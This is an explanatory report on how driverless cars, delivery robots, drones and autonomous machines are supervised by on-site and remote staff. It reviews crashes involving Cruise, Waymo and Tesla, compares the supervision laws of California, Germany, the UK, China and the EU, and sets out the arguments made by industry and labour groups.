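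Remote staff had no part in the decision to move. The car reached 7.7 mph at most, so it took at least two seconds, and probably three or four, to travel the 6 metres. That is too short for an assistant to connect, understand the scene and send a stop command. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired, found that the car sent its remote assistance centre a 14-second video about three minutes after the crash. The video showed the collision but ended before the dragging, so the first people to watch it could not learn from it that the car had moved with her underneath.

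A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, since the woman landed in front of the car with almost no warning. But anyone in the driver's seat would have felt the collision and known, even without seeing the woman, that the car should not move again. Drivers sometimes panic and do the wrong thing, but here the driver only had to keep a foot on the brake.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one. A car that never pulls over after a collision will sometimes block a live lane unnecessarily, but until someone knows where the injured person is, waiting in the lane is usually safer than moving.

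With no employee in the car, regulators also depended more on Cruise's recordings to learn what had happened. The California State Assembly describes claims that Cruise misrepresented the crash by pausing the video before the dragging. The California DMV took away Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and the company never got it back.

### The Santa Monica collision of January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school in Santa Monica and crossed the road quickly between two stopped vehicles. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account, from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026),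 is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. This is close to the best that remote assistance can do after a crash. The car stayed still by itself, and a person took part in the decision to move it. The Cruise car's software lacked that human input.

A safety driver would probably have made little difference to the collision, because the girl came out from behind a stopped vehicle and a car at 17 mph covers 7.6 metres in the second or so a person needs to react. Afterwards, a driver could have knelt beside her, asked whether anything hurt and kept other cars away. The agent in Michigan could do none of this. The NTSB has not published how long the call to 911 took.

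It mattered less that morning, because the girl could walk and whoever had driven her to school was presumably nearby. If the same car had knocked down a man on an empty street at 3 a.m., he would have depended, until an ambulance came, on what the agent could see through the cameras. The cameras might not show someone lying against a wheel.

### Tesla's withdrawal of monitors in Austin

Tesla began its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). The monitor normally sat in the passenger seat, without a steering wheel or pedals, so this was already weaker protection than a safety driver. For this reason, a monitor that July had to call a remote operator, who then drove the car into a fence.

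In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced that rides without a monitor had started. In March, Electrek (2026) reported that only one such car operated at a time, in a small part of the service area.

Tesla also moved some of its staff out of the cars and into vehicles that followed them. In February, The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reported that some cars still had chase vehicles, while remote operators worked from offices in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. A person in a chase car can't feel what the robotaxi is doing or grab its controls, but can reach an injured pedestrian within seconds and speak to police. A chase car needs its own driver, so it saves nothing on wages. It is mainly useful for testing whether the robotaxi can manage with nobody inside.

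DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes an account of a 13 February filing in California, in which Tesla argued that its in-car drivers and remote operators made its service more reliable than Waymo's, citing the December power cut as proof. The argument is fair, but it also counts against what Tesla was doing in Texas, where it was removing people from its cars.

Bonk's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that the whole Austin fleet appeared to run without monitors by August. The evidence came from a website that tracks the cars, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). Removing the monitors had taken about seven months from Musk's announcement.

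On 3 September Tesla launched the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. More than 40 were in service that day, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026). The next day NHTSA announced an investigation into whether Tesla was right to certify that the car meets federal safety standards. NHTSA's filing covers about 1,000 vehicles, and ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles* (2026) gives that as the number deployed in Austin. This seems wrong, since the Texas register listed only 463 Cybercabs on 25 October, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

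The investigation concerns the Cybercab's lack of manual controls. It did not follow a crash, and it doesn't examine how Tesla supervises the cars. But the missing controls also affect supervision, because without them a person at the scene has no built-in way to drive the car. A firefighter can't get into a Cybercab and move it, as firefighters in San Francisco did with Waymo's cars. NHTSA, as quoted by ABC News, says the car lacks "permanently attached" manual controls, so Tesla's staff may be able to plug some in. Otherwise, a Cybercab that can't continue must be driven remotely at up to 10 mph, pushed or towed.

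Passengers take over a small part of the on-site operator's job. The Cybercab has an emergency button that stops the car and connects the rider to an operator, according to Centrum.cz. A sober adult who sees the car heading for a closed road might press it in time, but passengers may be asleep, drunk or unsure whether the car is making a mistake. Many trips also have no passenger, and the cars in Santa Monica and on East Oltorf Street in Austin were empty.

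The investigation has not stopped the expansion. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas by 2 December and was due in Miami that month. It is unclear whether Tesla's 10 million miles include trips with a person supervising on board. Tesla also reports a more useful figure, 3.1 million miles without staff in the car between 22 January and 18 October. It counts no injuries over that distance, but Tesla Mag notes that the count excludes crashes in which the robotaxi did not make the first contact.

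In a September crash, a Cybercab with a passenger on board drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the kerb at up to 3 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). Nobody was hurt. At that speed, an attentive person with a brake pedal would have had several seconds to stop the car.

### Sidewalk robots

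Sidewalk delivery robots have never carried an operator, although companies often had someone walk beside them in early trials. The robots are light and slow, so a collision with one is much less dangerous than a collision with a car. When something else goes wrong, the nearest person is usually a member of the public.

In December 2018, a delivery robot made by Kiwi caught fire on the UC Berkeley campus. A passer-by put it out with a fire extinguisher. The company blamed a defective battery installed by mistake. A remote operator might have seen smoke on the camera, but could only have called for help.

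The following October in Pittsburgh, a robot from Starship Technologies stopped on the kerb ramp that Emily Ackerman needed to get her wheelchair off a busy road. She wrote in the magazine CityLab that the lights were changing and she had to force her chair up over the kerb. The University of Pittsburgh paused the trial. The robot's designers would normally want it to stop and wait at the edge of a road, but a person walking beside it would have pulled it out of her way.

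Remote operators have made mistakes. In September 2022, a Serve Robotics robot rolled through a police cordon outside a Los Angeles high school, where officers were responding to a shooting report that turned out to be a hoax. A bystander had lifted the tape, and Serve said a human operator had decided to go through. An on-site operator would have seen the officers' faces and probably turned back.

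A few well-known cases can't show how often such incidents happen. The federal rules that require robotaxi companies to report crashes generally don't cover sidewalk robots, so the public record consists mostly of videos and complaints.

### What happens to the evidence

When a safety driver takes over, there is a record that the driver thought the car was about to do something wrong. California calls such a takeover a disengagement. Since 2014 it has required companies to report each year how often their test drivers took control because the technology had failed or for another safety reason. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

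These reports were never a good way to rank companies, and the DMV warns against using them for that. Cautious drivers take over more often, and a company that tests on quiet streets will have fewer takeovers than one that tests downtown. A takeover also doesn't prove that a crash would have followed. If drivers took over 100 times and the car would have handled 95 of those situations, only the other five takeovers were necessary. Companies can estimate how many were necessary by rerunning each recording in a simulator, but the reporting rules don't require it.

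The disengagement reports did capture some unflagged errors, but that evidence is lost when the driver is removed. In a driverless test car, a disengagement meant that someone had to switch off the automated driving system for safety, which can't happen unless someone notices a problem. Companies with a deployment permit, which allows full commercial service, did not have to file the reports.

In April 2026 California replaced the reports with other measures. According to the California State Assembly, companies must now report system failures, miles driven and every "vehicle immobilization", both in testing and in commercial service. During testing they must also report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.

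An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, at the scene or remotely. The company has to report how long the stop lasted, what staff tried first, and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. These reports are much more useful than a disengagement count for judging a driverless service, but they leave out cars that wait for an answer and then drive on. Under this definition, Waymo would have to report the 62 cars that its crews and tow trucks retrieved during the power cut, but almost none of the other long stops.

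Unflagged errors can escape all of these measures. A car that drives into a closed lane or past a school bus hasn't stopped and may not have braked hard. A test driver who takes over may not have to report it either, because the rule covers takeovers in response to a system failure. Software that misreads a row of cones may be working as its developers wrote it. The DMV learns of the error only if the car crashes, or if a police officer sees it and issues a notice.

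Texas is harder to study from outside. Electrek reports that Tesla has consistently refused to share how often people intervened in its cars. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the monitors' takeovers before and after a software update, or check whether takeovers had become rare enough to justify removing the monitors.

A company can keep some of this evidence by leaving safety drivers in a small part of its fleet. If 50 cars each drove 150 miles a day with a driver, they would cover about 2.7 million miles a year. An error that happens once per 100,000 miles would occur about 27 times, with someone there to notice it. Seeing rarer errors that often would take more cars or more time.

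### The case for removing safety drivers

People are poor at monitoring when little happens. Before the Tempe crash, the safety driver had been looking at a phone instead of the road. If such lapses are common, removing the driver may add little risk.

Suppose a robotaxi makes a dangerous error without flagging it once per 100,000 miles, and the safety driver catches 60% of these errors. Removing the driver raises the number of uncaught errors from four to ten per million miles. Now suppose the software improves until it makes one such error per 10 million miles. The driver goes years without seeing one and perhaps catches only 20%, so removing the driver adds one uncaught error per 50 million miles. Drivers can also cause crashes by taking over when they shouldn't, which might cancel out even this small benefit of keeping them.

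Tesla's record gives this argument some support. According to Bloomberg, its Austin service reported 14 crashes in about eight months, when nearly all the cars had monitors. In August, a Cybercab with a monitor drove into a large water-filled pothole at 5 mph, according to AutoGuide. But these crashes happened despite the monitors, and as Electrek points out, nobody outside Tesla knows how many others the monitors prevented.

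The argument also assumes that the company knows its software's error rate, and takeovers by safety drivers are one of the main ways to measure it. A company that removes drivers early, on the grounds that they are bored, may be relying on a guess at that rate. Before removing drivers, its vehicles should at least have gone millions of miles in the same city and on the same kinds of road without a takeover that prevented a crash.

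Boredom is a much weaker argument against keeping a driver in the car when the driver's job is to help after a crash. Even a driver who had been half asleep all evening would have woken up when the Cruise car hit the woman. Checking on an injured person, talking to an officer or moving a car out of an ambulance's way doesn't require hours of vigilance. Roadside crews can replace some of this help, but they need to be close. A crew that arrives in 20 minutes can clear the road, but by then an ambulance should already have come for anyone who was hurt.

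Companies and regulators can also reverse the decision to remove the on-site operator. Waymo withdrew its driverless cars from freeways in November and has since run its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. The California DMV can now order a company to put a test driver or support staff back in its cars under certain conditions. In a car like the Cybercab, that person could press the stop button and help after a crash, but would have no wheel or pedals unless Tesla fitted some.

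## What the law requires of supervisors

An empty robotaxi has no one on board to carry out a driver's legal duties, such as obeying a police officer or staying at the scene of a crash. Lawmakers have had to decide which of these duties pass to remote staff, which pass to the company, and which still need a person at the vehicle. The table lists the main laws, several of which do not apply yet.

| Law | Robots it covers | Status in December 2026 |
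|---|---|---|
| California DMV regulations, Articles 3.7 and 3.8 | Driverless cars and trucks | Adopted 28 April 2026, with emergency-call duties from 1 July |
| California Senate Bill (SB) 1246 | Driverless cars and trucks | Signed 30 September 2026, operative from 1 July 2028 |
| German Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1l | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | In force since July 2021 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving road vehicles | Passed in May 2024, with the full scheme planned for late 2027 |
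| Chinese Ministry of Transport guidelines | Driverless taxis, buses and trucks | Issued in late 2023 on a trial basis |
| US drone rules, Part 107 | Drones under 55 pounds | In force |
| California farm machinery rule, section 3441 | Self-propelled farm machines | In force |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Autonomous mobile machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

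### Who counts as the supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated driving system and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first reach a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. Motional's cars request permission to cross a lane divider in a similar way. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The vehicle's keeper must make sure that someone does the supervisor's job.

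Britain's Automated Vehicles Act assigns supervision to a company. A vehicle that travels with nobody responsible on board needs a licensed operator, who has general responsibility for detecting problems during the journey and responding to them. The word "detecting" could prove important, because a company that only answered help requests might struggle to show that it was detecting unflagged errors.

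The same Act limits how closely a person may watch. A vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. To be authorised, a car must therefore be safe without somebody watching the video, ready to press a stop button, and any watching is an additional safeguard.

California licenses the company and regulates remote drivers and remote assistants. According to a summary by the California State Assembly, the state defines both roles much as SAE J3016 does.

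A worker's legal duties therefore depend on whether the work counts as driving or as assistance. Tesla's operators, who steer cars at up to 10 mph in Texas, would clearly be remote drivers if they did the same in California. Waymo's unused tool for moving a car slowly onto the shoulder is a harder case, since Waymo doesn't count its use as remote driving. If the DMV disagreed, every agent who used the tool would need a remote driver's permit.

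### Licences and training

The California DMV sets a much higher bar for remote drivers than for remote assistants.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Permit from the DMV | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the past three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No stated requirement |
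| Training | Certified for each type of task | Certified for each type of request |
| Company must describe how it prevents fatigue | Yes | No |

The agent who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin was an assistant, and that answer released the car. The difference between the rules for assistants and drivers would make sense if assistants' mistakes only made cars wait. A clean driving record would do little to prevent this kind of mistake, so the DMV's requirement for training on each type of request is probably more useful. The lack of a fatigue rule for assistants is harder to defend, because a tired assistant can misread a strobing light as easily as a tired driver can.

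The rules on working hours have the same gap. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must follow the rules for ordinary truckers, which allow 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour window. The California State Assembly notes that remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although a taxi driver must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving. Remote assistants have no limit on their hours for either kind of vehicle. Aurora's specialists, who work 12-hour shifts, would count as assistants if the company brought its service to California.

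The DMV confirmed to the legislative committee that it accepts valid foreign licences, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines qualify under the April rules.

SB 1246 will tighten this, but only for remote drivers. From July 2028, they must be in the United States and hold a licence valid for operation in California, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). In the law's opening findings, published in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), the Legislature declares that people "providing remote input" must also be in the country because of the risk of longer latency, but the digest lists no such rule for assistants.

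The location rule may move very few jobs, because Waymo classes its agents in the Philippines as assistants rather than drivers, and Tesla's remote drivers already work in the United States. The rule would matter if a regulator decided that some of Waymo's agents were driving, or if another company wanted to set up remote driving from abroad.

Germany requires more of its technical supervisors than California does of either group. Under a 2022 implementing regulation, they need a technical qualification in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, as well as training and a driving licence. An engineer may understand a sensor fault better than a former taxi driver, but an engineering degree is less clearly useful for interpreting a police officer's gesture.

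### How many robots per person

None of the German, British or Californian laws sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. California's DMV instead requires a company to describe how it assigns requests and calculates how many agents it needs at a given time. The DMV can object to a poor method, but the regulation gives no number that an outsider could use to check the company.

China's Ministry of Transport guidelines from 2023 allow a fully driverless taxi to run with a remote safety operator instead of one on board if the city government agrees, but they require at least one operator for every three cars. Practice seems to have become less strict since then. In 2025 Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, told investors that it was working towards one remote assistant for 30 cars. An assistant who answers requests may not be the same as the guidelines' "safety operator", so the two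 ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, Pony.ai is unlikely to have planned for 30 if it expected every city to enforce a limit of three.

The official digest of California's SB 1246, as signed, contains no ratio of remote workers to vehicles. GovBuddy's summary of the bill lists a minimum of one remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, which matches the Chinese figure, but it seems to describe an earlier version. Claims that California now has a one-to-three rule may therefore be based on that version.

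A rule limiting each person to three cars would have been very expensive. A fleet of 3,000 cars, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. If each car needed 20 seconds of help every 20 minutes, a person with three cars would be busy about 5% of the time.

The extra people would be useful in an emergency. In the earlier example of a power cut, 1,000 cars needed 333 agents, almost exactly one for every three. But a company could prepare for that more cheaply, for example by making the cars request help less often or by pausing the service early. A fixed ratio would also require the same staffing for a fleet whose cars rarely need help as for one of equal size whose cars need it constantly.

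SB 1246 instead requires the company to secure enough network capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to run at once. The company must also have enough staff to respond "immediately" to every call or incident for which someone requests support. There is an exception when a wider telecommunications failure, outside the company's direct control, cuts a car's connection.

This rule could be demanding if regulators enforce it. Waymo's cars did not get immediate answers during the San Francisco power cut, but the company could have invoked the exception because it said the outage had affected local connectivity. A regulator would then have to work out how many cars were waiting because of the network and how many because all the agents were busy. The rule also depends on the company's own estimate, and before December 2025 Waymo might well have estimated too low.

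#### One pilot, one drone

The strictest limit in the United States on how many robots one person may supervise applies to drones. Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's rule for small drones, bars anyone from acting as remote pilot of more than one aircraft at a time. Pilots must also keep the drone in sight and hold a certificate, which requires a knowledge test.

The FAA can waive the one-drone limit for an operator that shows it can fly several safely, so each fleet operator needs its own waiver. The FAA can also waive the requirement to keep the drone in sight, but not for a company that carries other people's goods for payment. Delivery companies that fly beyond sight therefore work under Part 135, the rules for small airlines, with exemptions from the parts that assume a pilot on board.

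In August 2025 the FAA proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. The proposal drops the assumption of one pilot for each drone. A company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators who oversee flights and can step in. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The proposal caps fleet size for some companies, rather than for each person. For example, a company with a package-delivery permit could have up to 100 active aircraft.

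The FAA wrote the one-drone limit for people who fly by hand, so it looks overcautious next to the five to ten drones that the FleetScape researchers considered practical. The FAA can waive the limit once a company shows that its drones mostly fly themselves. This is reasonable because the right number depends heavily on the task.

### Response times

Most of the deadlines in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* concern emergency workers. The rules largely carry out Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law. Since 1 July 2026, a company with driverless cars in service must answer its emergency telephone line within 30 seconds. A police officer or firefighter beside the car must also be able to reach remote staff within 30 seconds through a voice device on the vehicle. The 2024 law exempts heavy trucks from the voice device but not from the telephone line.

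During the San Francisco power cut, the dispatchers' 31 calls to Waymo took about five minutes each. If someone had answered each call just within the new limit, the dispatchers would have waited less than 16 minutes in total.

Because a quick answer helps only if the person answering can act, the regulation requires staff who have "situational awareness" of the vehicle and can immobilise it, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. The statute is worded more broadly, requiring the person on the phone to have situational awareness of all the company's vehicles on public roads. No one could keep track of 3,000 cars the way the FleetScape pilots tried to keep track of ten drones. In practice the requirement probably means a map showing the position and status of every car, which is what a dispatcher with a blocked fire engine needs.

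Emergency officials can also send a "geofencing message", which names an area that the cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet, but the rule sets no deadline for the cars to be gone. Waymo could have met the limit for both messages dispatchers sent about a fire during the power cut and still had a car in the way, for instance if the car was stuck behind others. SB 1246 adds a duty to acknowledge each message within two minutes, so a dispatcher will at least know that it arrived.

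The law sets no deadline in seconds for remote assistance itself. A car that requests help determining whether a school bus has its signals on may legally wait as long as the agent takes to answer. This is probably right, because a time limit would push agents to answer quickly, and the Austin case suggests that they sometimes need longer. The harm from a long wait depends on where the car is standing, so a limit on how long it may block a lane would make more sense than a limit on how long an agent may take to answer.

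### The power to stop a robot

Every regime for road vehicles gives a person working remotely the power to stop them. In California, remote drivers and remote assistants must be able to bring a car to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there. During a traffic stop or an inspection, they may not let it move unless an officer tells them to. In Germany, supervisors must switch off the automated driving system without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.

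The power to stop a car is of little use against an error the car hasn't flagged if nobody is watching. California's rules require companies to continuously monitor the status of each vehicle and its connection. But a car that had just driven between the cones into a closed lane would presumably still show normal readings for its sensors, battery and network link. Neither the German nor the Californian rules require anyone to watch the road through the cameras, and the British definition discourages companies from relying on someone doing so.

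This isn't necessarily a mistake. Because of the vigilance decrement, requiring people to watch thousands of quiet video feeds could cost a great deal and catch few errors. But without that requirement, the law relies mainly on the software, and on testing before the cars go into service, to prevent the errors that a remote supervisor is least likely to hear about.

Supervisors also can't intervene when the connection fails. German law requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link. California's DMV requires a redundant communications network and a description of what the car does if the link fails. A description can cover more possibilities than a single fixed rule, but the DMV has to recognise a bad description. For example, a company could describe stopping in the lane, as Apollo Go's cars did in Wuhan, as a safe response.

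#### Machines and AI systems in Europe

The EU Machinery Regulation contains the most detailed requirement for autonomous machines off the road, such as vehicles in a warehouse or on a building site. It defines a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely receive information and alerts from a machine and give it limited orders. The supervisor can start the machine, stop it, or send it to a safe position, but can't use this function to steer it through its work. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves, directly or through a camera. If the supervisory function isn't active, the machine must not be able to run.

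That last condition is much stricter than the rules for robotaxis, which may keep driving while they look for a place to stop. A forklift in a warehouse can usually stop immediately without putting anyone at risk, but a car on a freeway can't. The regulation excludes most vehicles that have their own EU approval system for road use.

Article 14 of the AI Act is broader and vaguer, requiring the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. For certain systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A comparable rule for stopped school buses would have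 required a second agent in Austin.

Article 14, however, has little direct effect on robot fleets. Cars, farm tractors and aircraft remain under their own approval laws, and the EU need only take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 14 covers other robots only if their AI counts as high-risk. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July postpones them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

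The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles provide for a "remote intervention operator", who can carry out certain tasks from outside the vehicle but may not drive it. A service like Tesla's, which uses direct remote control as a last resort, would therefore need a different legal basis. Germany created one with a regulation that has allowed remote driving on a five-year trial since December 2025.

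### People on site

Before a company may take the driver out of a car in California, it must test with one for at least 50,000 miles in the places and conditions where the car will work. For heavy trucks the minimum is 500,000 miles, of which 400,000 can be in other states. 50,000 miles is a short distance for finding rare errors. If a car makes a dangerous error once per 100,000 miles on average, it has a 61% chance of finishing the test without making one. For a truck with the same error rate, the chance over 500,000 miles is below 1%. The DMV also asks for other evidence of safety.

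The April rules do not require companies to send anyone to the scene when a vehicle has no driver. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that companies had no legal duty to help on site after a crash or an obstruction, which could leave local emergency crews to deal with it. Conklin was writing for the League of California Cities, which supported SB 1246 and whose members would otherwise pay for those crews, but police and firefighters in San Francisco did encounter this gap during the power cut.

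SB 1246 fills this gap with "local incident technicians". According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, companies must send one immediately in cases including a crash or incident that immobilises a vehicle, blocks traffic or creates a hazard, and any request from an emergency official or a 911 dispatch centre. Technicians must be able to move the vehicle by hand or tow it.

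The law doesn't specify how soon technicians must arrive. The DMV has until 1 July 2028 to adopt guidelines on reasonable response times. An earlier version of the bill was stricter. In *No Driver, No Oversight?*, the office of Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, promised emergency workers a company contact on the spot within ten minutes. That would be hard to achieve in gridlock. Missy Cummings estimates that a robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve, which suggests how far companies may be from meeting that limit. But if the guidelines require only what companies already do, the technicians will add little.

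The law also covers vehicles like Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals for a firefighter to use. Remote staff must be able to move such a vehicle as an official directs, turn it off and keep it still, or put it in neutral so that people can push it. Staff need a working connection to do any of these, but people can still push a vehicle already in neutral if the connection fails.

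When a problem affects a whole fleet, the company must immediately tell local authorities where its vehicles are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians to any vehicles it can't recover remotely. In San Francisco, this would have spared dispatchers some calls and could have shown firefighters which streets to avoid.

#### A driver on every tractor

California is much stricter about tractors than about robotaxis. Section 3441 of the state's workplace safety rules requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator stationed at the controls whenever it moves under its own power. The exceptions are mostly for very slow machines with a stop control within a worker's reach. A farmer who starts a driverless tractor and follows it on a tablet from the farmhouse would normally break the rule. In 2022 the state's standards board rejected a petition from the manufacturer Monarch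 Tractor to change the rule.

A robotaxi may carry a passenger through San Francisco with no employee on board, but a tractor in an empty field needs someone at the wheel. The tractor rule was written long before driverless tractors existed, to protect farm workers, who may be bending down in the crop a few metres from the machine. That risk is serious, but a company could also reduce it by keeping workers out of the field while the tractor runs, or by having someone nearby with a stop button. Neither measure would meet the rule's requirement.

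### What happens to a company that breaks the rules

Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it had few options when a company's cars caused less serious problems. In August 2023, after a series of incidents with Cruise's cars, it had to negotiate with the company to halve its fleet voluntarily. The DMV can now order a company to run fewer cars, limit the areas, road types or hours in which they drive, or put a test driver or support staff back on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, the restriction can take effect immediately. The November order that took Waymo off California's freeways was one such restriction.

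The DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving software. Read literally, this rule could apply to every driverless Waymo in California, because the recall over closed freeway lanes covered the whole fleet. A narrower restriction seems much more sensible when the fault occurs on one type of road.

Police in California can now issue the company a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In September 2025, before they had this power, officers in San Bruno watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn and couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. News reports call the notice a citation, but the California State Assembly notes that it carries no set penalty. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The company then has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked the behaviour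 as dangerous.

The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so the regulator may depend on the company to report its own violation, which is a strange weakness in a system meant to count violations. Koopman says in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) that a fine of several hundred dollars wouldn't mean much to a big company, and that how the information is used matters more. If it reaches the DMV, a notice for a car that drove past a school bus could reveal a mistake that crash and immobilisation reports would miss.

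SB 1246 adds penalties that cities and counties can pursue in court. If a vehicle blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes, the company may have to pay up to $10,000 for that vehicle. Waymo might have faced a penalty when one of its disabled vehicles delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes in December 2025, but it would not face one for a 25-minute delay, even though that could easily kill a patient. The penalty therefore punishes companies that fail to clear a vehicle at all, but gives them little extra reason to clear it in five minutes instead of 20.

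The reporting duties may matter more. Companies must give the DMV quarterly records of immobilisations, obstructions, crashes and technicians' response times, and the DMV must publish summary figures for each company. From 2028 it will be much harder for a company to withhold how long its cars blocked traffic, as Waymo did after the power cut. The list of records doesn't include how often cars request help or how often agents answer wrongly, and all outside judgements of remote assistance lack those figures.

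### What federal law leaves open

In the US, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. NHTSA sets equipment standards, orders companies to report crashes and can force recalls. It doesn't license the people who assist driverless cars, limit how many cars each person supports, or require them to answer within a certain time. Federal law generally prevents states from setting their own design standards where a federal one exists, which may be one reason California's rules mostly cover staff, permits and procedures.

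The US federal government plans to regulate automated vehicles but has so far imposed few obligations. The Department of Transportation's national strategy for automated vehicles, released on 3 September 2026, announces future rules but creates none. According to Legal 500, the planned rules include an early step towards performance standards for automated driving systems. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency workers. Holland & Knight expects no action on the bill in the current Congress. In a July letter on first responders, NHTSA threatened enforcement against individual developers, but a letter can't create a general duty.

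Companies face different rules in each state, so a remote operator who could work legally in Austin might need a permit in San Francisco. Texas requires companies to get state authorisation and file a plan for dealing with first responders, but it has no equivalent of California's separate qualifications for remote drivers and assistants.

The federal government regulates truck drivers directly, so its rules for trucks go further, and some assume that a person is on board. When a truck stops on a highway, for example, the driver must put warning triangles on the road within ten minutes, which no remote assistant can do. Aurora asked to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused in 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025.

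### Why the regimes differ

The rules differ partly because of who wrote them and for what. The FAA adapted rules for pilots, so it began with one certified person per aircraft. California's workplace regulator began with a tractor driver. Germany and Britain wrote new laws for driverless vehicles, so they could consider from the start what a supervisor of several vehicles would do. The older rules tend to require a person in a particular place, while the newer ones tend to require that somebody perform a particular function.

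The consequences of stopping also differ. A warehouse machine that halts when its supervisor disconnects causes only minor inconvenience, so the EU can require it to halt. A driverless taxi that stops may block an ambulance, which is why California has so many rules about telephones, voice links and tow crews. California also adopted most of those rules after particular failures. Emergency workers in San Francisco complained about blocked fire crews in 2023, and the state passed the hotline law the next year. The blackout came in December 2025, and SB 1246 passed nine months later. Texas has a large driverless fleet too, but its government has generally preferred lighter regulation.

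There is also disagreement about whether the law should prescribe staffing or results. A staffing ratio is easy to check, since an inspector can count people and cars, but no one knows the right ratio, and it would change with every software release. A rule about results, such as how long cars may block a lane, lets each company find the cheapest way to comply, but it works only if the regulator gets honest data. China and the FAA started with ratios when little data was available, and both have since moved towards more flexible arrangements.

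### Industry and labour positions on SB 1246

The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argued in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that rules should focus on results. It criticised an earlier version of the bill for "inflexible mandates with arbitrary criteria", and objected that it treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike although their tasks are very different. The final law partly meets this second objection, since the location and licence rule now covers only remote drivers.

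Driverless vehicle companies did not actively support the bill, according to Legal 500, but amendments seem to have addressed some of their concerns. They had been more positive about the DMV's April rules. Jeff Farrah, head of the industry's trade association, said those rules gave companies "a clear, workable path" to test and deploy (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). Aurora also welcomed the rules because they opened California to driverless trucks for the first time.

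Unions, emergency workers and local governments backed SB 1246. The service workers' union SEIU 1021 argued in *SB 1246 advances, brings California one step closer* that the bill would support emergency crews when driverless vehicles get in their way and let cities fine the companies responsible. The article shows gig workers, many of whom compete with robotaxis for passengers, at a rally in March. The law's findings also mention the displacement of transport workers as a concern alongside safety.

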